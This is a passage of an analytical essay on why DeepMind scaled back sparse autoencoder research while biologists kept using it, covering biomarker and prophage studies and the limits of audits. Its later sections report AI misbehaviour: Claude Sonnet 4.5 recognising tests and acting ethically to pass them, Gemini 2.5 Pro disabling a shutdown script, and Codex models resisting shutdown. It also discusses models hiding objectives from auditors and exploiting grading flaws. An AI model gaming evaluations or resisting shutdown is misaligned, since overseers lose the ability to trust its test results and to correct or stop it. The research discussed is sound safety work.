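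| Biomarkers | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell releasing the DNA | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is a nearly ideal case of discovery. Anyone with suitable blood samples can measure fragment length and repeat the test, so it does not matter whether the SAE missed other signals or a different seed would have produced a different nine features. The final classifier also failed to detect Parkinson's disease (AUC 0.51), which is some evidence that it does not respond to brain disease in general.

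The result is preliminary. With only 25 people, the intervals overlap too widely to establish that fragment length beats methylation. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length might reflect a confounder, such as a difference in how the data were collected, and says that establishing a biological mechanism would take experiments beyond the scope of the work. It's also unclear how much the SAE contributed, because Goodfire compares the new biomarkers with older ones but doesn't compare the SAE with simpler ways of reaching the same idea, such as checking whether the classifier's predictions correlate with basic properties of the fragments.

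### Candidates that have not reached the laboratory

Most successes in these projects recovered what people already knew. The findings that might be new have received much weaker checks.

| Project | Possible new finding | Strongest check so far |
|---|---|---|
| InterPLM (Simon and Zou) | Binding sites in bacterial enzymes | Similarity to an annotated protein |
| Protein probes (Adams and colleagues) | Predictive features with no known function | Held-out prediction by the whole probe |
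| Evo 2 | Prophages that geNomad missed | Presence of typical genes |
| Butterflies (Beattie and colleagues) | None claimed | – |
| Alzheimer's disease (Goodfire) | Fragment length as a biomarker | Held-out prediction in 25 people |

None of these five projects reports a new laboratory or field measurement that confirmed any of its candidates. This is a small selection, and other groups may have gone further. But the work often cited as evidence that biology has outside checks mainly shows that such checks are possible.

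Goodfire's article on the Alzheimer's experiment calls the result an early proof of concept and says that tests on larger groups are under way. Publicity can obscure how preliminary the result is. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* describes it as the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model such as Pleiades. According to Goodfire, Prima Mente has a laboratory where it tests hypotheses from its models, so a stronger check could follow.

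### When a doctor needs a trustworthy negative

The same biological models have uses in which misses do harm. Goodfire also offers predictions of whether each of the 4.2 million genetic variants in ClinVar, a public database, causes disease. A prediction that a variant is harmless is a claim of absence, and a doctor who believes it may stop looking for the cause of a patient's illness. A company might also want to certify that a strain of bacteria contains no prophage. In tests by Lindsey and colleagues, the classifier on Evo 2's activations found about 74 percent of the known prophage DNA and geNomad found about 87 percent, so a negative result from either would be weak evidence that a strain has none.

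A blood test for Alzheimer's would face this demand too. Goodfire says Prima Mente wants to move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Suppose such a test catches 75 percent of patients and correctly clears 75 percent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease, it would miss 25 patients and clear 675 healthy people. About 3.6 percent of those with a negative result would have the disease, compared with 10 percent before the test. Whether that is good enough depends on what doctors do after a negative result.

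The standard therefore depends on how a tool is used, not on the field. A biologist can ignore what the dictionary missed when choosing proteins to study, but not when certifying a bacterial strain. Safety researchers can also ignore it when they use a feature to find faults in a dataset, even though they work on AI.

Medicine has an advantage over safety auditing in establishing trustworthy negatives, because it can measure how often a test misses cases. A study of 25 people is too small to do this well. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's and the test caught all 12, the study would show only that the true detection rate is at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With 300 patients and a detection rate near 75 percent, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Doctors can find 300 patients diagnosed from other evidence, but safety auditors have no comparable supply of models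 known to have developed a hidden objective on their own.

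## Whether different standards explain the timing

Clean audits that turned out to be wrong cannot explain why safety researchers became less enthusiastic about SAEs in 2025, because hardly anyone had tested a clean audit. Models with known natural flaws were scarce, and the published auditing games either included no sound models or did not use SAEs until the game was over. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes a similar obstacle for strategic deception. Researchers can hardly test whether a detector would catch it without examples that they are reasonably confident are genuine. Safety researchers must therefore have had other reasons, and DeepMind's team published its own.

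### The order of events

SAEs build on decades of research into sparse coding, and Barez and colleagues cite work from as early as 1996. Researchers applied SAEs to language models first and to biology about a year later.

| Date | Language models and safety | Biology and vision |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Elhage and colleagues hope for a complete list of a model's features | – |
| 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues train SAEs on language models | – |
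| 2024 | SAEs reach Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4; Chanin and colleagues report feature absorption | Simon and Zou train SAEs on a protein model |
| 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues and Wu and colleagues report weak results against baselines; DeepMind deprioritises SAE research in March | Adams and colleagues predict protein properties; Beattie and colleagues study fish and butterflies |
| 2026 | SAEs add little in AuditBench and in the prediction tests by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues | Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues test Evo 2's prophage feature against standard tools |

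Biologists took up SAEs before DeepMind slowed its work on them, when the best-known results on language models were still encouraging. Work on image models had also begun. In the March 2025 announcement, Smith and colleagues listed an application to diffusion models, which generate images, among the "signs of life" for SAEs. The question is why DeepMind slowed down while the biologists and image-model researchers carried on.

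### DeepMind's reasons

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, gave his reasons in an exchange that Marks copied into the discussion under the announcement:

- Several attempts to use SAEs on practical tasks had failed.
- Flaws had come to light, including absorption, missing features and low sensitivity.
- The few successes seemed niche or contrived, or came only from discovery. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, Nanda argued, good uses should not be so hard to find.

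Smith and colleagues called the result of the experiment on harmful requests disheartening, but not enough on its own to change direction. Other groups had reported similar failures in classification, steering and unlearning (making a model lose specific knowledge). Smith and colleagues gave little weight to any single failure, because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs best. They were more worried that so many attempts had produced so few successes.

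They also thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs. In their view, the investment made most sense if SAEs were going to transform everything else researchers wanted to do with interpretability, which now looked unlikely. They still considered future work on SAEs valuable, but wanted it to focus on why SAEs fail at practical tasks and on cheaper ways to train them.

None of these reasons required an SAE to prove that a model was safe. Smith and colleagues wrote that a decent approximation might well be enough to debug strange failures or detect deception. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with such ambitious tasks, SAEs should already make something possible that simpler methods did not. They judged SAEs by their usefulness compared with a baseline, and tested this on a concept they could name in advance. Missing features and low sensitivity do the most harm to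 assurance, but Nanda mentioned them only as two flaws among several.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave a fuller account. It calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery" but advises researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset for it. Its main examples of useful SAE results are discoveries. In one, researchers studying hallucinations came across features that seemed to track whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent answers, or say "I don't know" to simple questions. A footnote mentions a counterexample in which the concept was already known. SAEs seemed better for building classifiers that detect personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

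This account also helps explain why the change came in 2025. For much of 2024, the team had judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Better scores did not show what an SAE could be used for, and the team now thinks it would have learned much faster from practical tasks. The essay is a retrospective by the people who made the decision, so it may make the decision look more orderly than it was. But the March announcement gives much the same reasons, and also singles out exploratory debugging as a use worth keeping.

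### Where SAEs stayed in use

DeepMind deprioritised research on SAEs but kept training them. Nine months later, it released SAEs and related tools for every size of Gemma 3, its newer family of open models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. DeepMind believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

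In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team repeated that fundamental research on SAEs was no longer a priority, but hoped other researchers would find the tools useful. The new SAEs used Matryoshka training, a change to the loss that reduces feature absorption and that Smith and colleagues had cited in March as a reason for optimism.

The release makes the mismatch with biology look smaller. Many of the biologists and vision researchers used SAEs without trying to improve the method, and DeepMind still thought SAEs were worth using. Comparing DeepMind's research priorities with biologists' choice of tools therefore exaggerates how far the two groups disagreed.

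Anthropic, meanwhile, kept working on related methods. While people were still discussing DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic published results from cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs but reproduce what a model's layers compute instead of what they store. One participant in the thread Marks had started called this work exciting but thought SAEs had still delivered too little for the effort put into them. Anthropic's auditors kept using interpretability tools on new models into 2026. According to Google DeepMind, a five-person team at Anthropic under Jack Lindsey uses features, probes and steering to explore odd behaviour until it works out what is happening.

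Anthropic's leadership also continued to hope for something close to assurance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that if people could look inside models, they might be able to "systematically block all jailbreaks". Saying that all jailbreaks have been blocked means claiming the absence of any that still work. If a demanding standard were enough to turn people away from SAEs, Anthropic should have lost interest in them at least as much as DeepMind did. But Amodei was writing about interpretability in general, and his essay may not reflect what researchers expected from SAEs.

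### Nanda's essay on deceptive AI

Two months after DeepMind's decision, Nanda (2025) addressed assurance directly in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, arguing that current lines of research were unlikely to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor a model's safety. Nanda wrote that proving the absence of circuits for deception seemed incredibly hard, and asked, "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" Readers debated this passage in the comments.

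One reader proposed a way around this. If researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Another replied that existing explanations accounted for only about 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of a model they covered. A further objection was that an SAE's reconstruction can carry unwanted information in the exact strengths of its features, or through features that do not mean quite what people think. A model rebuilt from those features could therefore still contain something nobody had understood.

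The essay supports the view that assurance is too high a standard for current tools, but it is weak evidence that this view caused the decision in March. It was published after the decision, and its argument covers interpretability in general, including the probes that had outperformed SAEs. Nanda still recommended interpretability for discovery, to suggest hypotheses that other methods could verify.

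Some safety researchers were never enthusiastic about interpretability. In the same comments, a researcher who works on AI control, the study of how to use untrusted models safely, complained of several years of unreasonable emphasis on interpretability.

### The methods that took over

Many safety researchers left SAEs for simpler tools. If they had been looking for assurance, they should have moved instead to tools better at showing that unknown dangers are absent. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists lightweight methods such as steering and probing as a separate research agenda, an alternative to complete reverse engineering. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had become a "big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

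An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows what steering could contribute. Google DeepMind recounts that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector for awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

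Subtracting the vector could instead have caused the misaligned behaviour it seemed to reveal, if the vector contained concepts related to misalignment. DeepMind's team considers this unlikely. If the team is right, an interpretability method showed that a clean result could not be trusted. This is valuable to an auditor, but the method did so by finding misaligned behaviour, and it did not establish that the model had no other problems.

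In another case, DeepMind's researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through a list of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and did not need its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused by two instructions it could not both follow. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. The explanation may not carry over to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction.

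Probes and steering vectors require someone to choose a concept first. Reading a model's reasoning can reveal surprises, but only about things the model writes down. None of these methods provides a list of everything a model represents, which was the main attraction of SAEs for assurance. The team's preference for these other methods suggests that it mostly wanted better answers to questions it could already ask. Some of those questions concern safety monitoring, where a good probe can support a claim that a known danger is rare.

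### What the rival explanations predict

Several explanations could account for the broad pattern in which DeepMind became less enthusiastic about the tools while biology and vision researchers kept using them. These explanations differ in what else they predict.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Different standards for discovery and assurance | In every field, researchers drop SAEs for claims of absence and keep them for suggestions |
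| Known and unknown concepts | SAEs lose to probes on known concepts in biology too |
| Language models can be questioned | SAEs are most useful on models that cannot or will not explain themselves |
| Publication lag | Biology and vision cool later, after about the same delay as they adopted |
| Free tools | Use grows fastest where ready-made SAEs exist |
| Missing baselines | Results in biology and vision shrink when someone adds strong comparisons |
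| Higher hopes and other options | Those who expected most from SAEs cool most, even where SAEs work |

The prediction about standards has been only half tested. Safety researchers did keep using SAEs for suggestions. But the biological projects described earlier did not use SAEs to certify that something was absent, so they cannot show whether biologists would have abandoned SAEs for that purpose.

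The distinction between known and unknown concepts comes closest to what DeepMind's team wrote in December, and it has some support outside language models. When Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues compared ways of finding prophages, a classifier trained on Evo 2's activations did better than the SAE feature, just as probes had done better than SAEs at detecting harmful requests. Peng and colleagues propose the distinction to reconcile competing accounts of SAEs, and it explains the result of DeepMind's experiment well. It does not explain why the team was so disappointed, given that SAEs remained useful for unknown concepts.

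### Asking the model

Researchers can ask a language model what it is doing or read its reasoning, as they did with Gemini. In AuditBench, the most successful tools were black-box methods that prompted the model in many different ways. A protein model gives researchers only activations and predictions about amino acids, so they have fewer alternatives to SAEs. This difference probably explains part of the mismatch.

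However, SAEs gave little benefit in AuditBench, where the models had been trained not to confess. If SAEs lose their advantage because language models can explain themselves, they should regain it when a model refuses to. In the work on headlines, researchers could ask a language model for hypotheses, yet the developers of the SAE method reported that their method did better. Biology is not always short of labels either, since Swiss-Prot supplied *InterPLM* with annotations for 433 concepts, but a protein model cannot describe in words what it has learned beyond those annotations.

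### Delay and the cost of entry

*InterPLM* appeared about a year after the first SAEs on language models. If doubts spread at the same speed as enthusiasm, they should have reached biology around the spring of 2026. Some sceptical results appeared that year. The prophage feature did worse than established tools, and a test with annotated photographs showed that SAE features in image models can miss rare properties. Neither result shows a field changing direction. A two-year delay would be as plausible as a one-year delay, so this explanation is still hard to refute.

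Counts of publications by field could mislead, because a paper that appears in late 2025 may follow from a decision made in 2024. A more useful measure would be how many of the groups that completed an SAE project by the end of 2025 then started another.

Free tools don't explain the difference between fields well, because the best-known free SAEs are for language models. Anyone can explore features from the newer Gemma collection in a browser through Google DeepMind's demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. Simon and Zou had to train their own SAEs, as did Beattie and colleagues. If free access drove adoption, research on language models should have gained most.

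Low training costs may have mattered more. *InterPLM* involved 120 SAEs, each with 10,240 features in a space of 320 dimensions. Counting an encoder and a decoder for each, that makes about 790 million weights:

120 × 2 × 10,240 × 320 ≈ 790 million

This is less than a thousandth of the parameters that DeepMind trained for Gemma Scope 2. When a method takes so little training, a biologist can reasonably try it even if it is only slightly better than the alternatives, or if nobody yet knows whether it is better. A laboratory needs a stronger reason to train SAEs on a very large language model.

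### Baselines that adopters have not run

Enthusiasm for SAEs outside DeepMind may depend partly on weak comparisons. DeepMind's own doubts grew once it and others compared SAEs with simple methods on practical tasks. In biology, Goodfire has not compared its SAE with simpler ways of identifying fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's disease, and Simon and Zou did not compare their features with a random dictionary.

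But stronger baselines do not always remove the advantage. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs that clearly beat clustering and PCA, and Movva and colleagues reported that their method beat four alternatives, though neither study included a random dictionary. At present, missing baselines can explain why some biologists are more confident than their evidence justifies, but not why every group outside safety continued.

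### High hopes and better uses of time

The explanation with the best direct evidence is high hopes, which Google DeepMind's team named as a reason. The team writes that it deprioritised SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them, though it did not think them useless. Nanda had said in the earlier exchange that he would have been happy with SAEs that did slightly worse than probes. The size of the gap troubled him because it implied that SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

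By 2025, the team also had more attractive subjects to study than SAEs. Language models had begun to show behaviour that safety researchers had only theorised about, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in how they were graded. DeepMind's essay argues that a researcher could much more easily have a large impact by studying reasoning models than by working on SAEs, and that most existing interpretability methods struggle with large models, long chains of reasoning and agents that act over many steps. Biologists studying ESM-2 faced no such change, because the model they wanted to understand stayed the same.

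If the team moved away from SAEs because it had found better uses for its time, it should also have moved away from other ambitious interpretability work. The explanation about standards does not predict this. The December essay announces this broader shift, from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems on which researchers can measure progress.

### How much of the mismatch standards can carry

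High hopes and demanding standards overlap because some of the highest hopes were for assurance. A researcher who expects a complete list of a model's features has reason to invest far more in SAEs than one who wants a few good leads, and will be more disappointed if the list is incomplete. The difference in standards probably increased the disappointment, even though nobody had measured whether clean audits could be trusted.

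Two hypothetical cases help separate the effect of the standard from the effects of other causes. If safety researchers had wanted only leads, probes would still have beaten SAEs at detecting harmful requests, and reasoning models would still have competed for the team's attention. DeepMind would probably have reduced its SAE research anyway, though it might have had less of it to reduce. If the team had wanted assurance and SAEs had clearly beaten probes, it would probably have continued its SAE research despite the missing features, because no experiment had shown that a clean audit was worthless.

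If that reasoning is right, the difference in standards explains well under half of the mismatch. It explains much about which uses researchers kept SAEs for and something about how large the disappointment was, but little about when it came. Comparisons with baselines, high hopes and new research opportunities explain the timing better. Part of the mismatch needs no explanation, because DeepMind kept releasing SAEs and Anthropic kept developing related tools.

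This judgement rests on one team's published reasons and a small selection of projects in other fields, so new evidence could change it. The share of the timing explained by different standards should rise if biologists tried to use SAEs to certify that something was absent, gave up because of what the SAEs missed, and still used them to suggest hypotheses. It should fall if biologists who want only hypotheses abandon SAEs after running stronger baselines.
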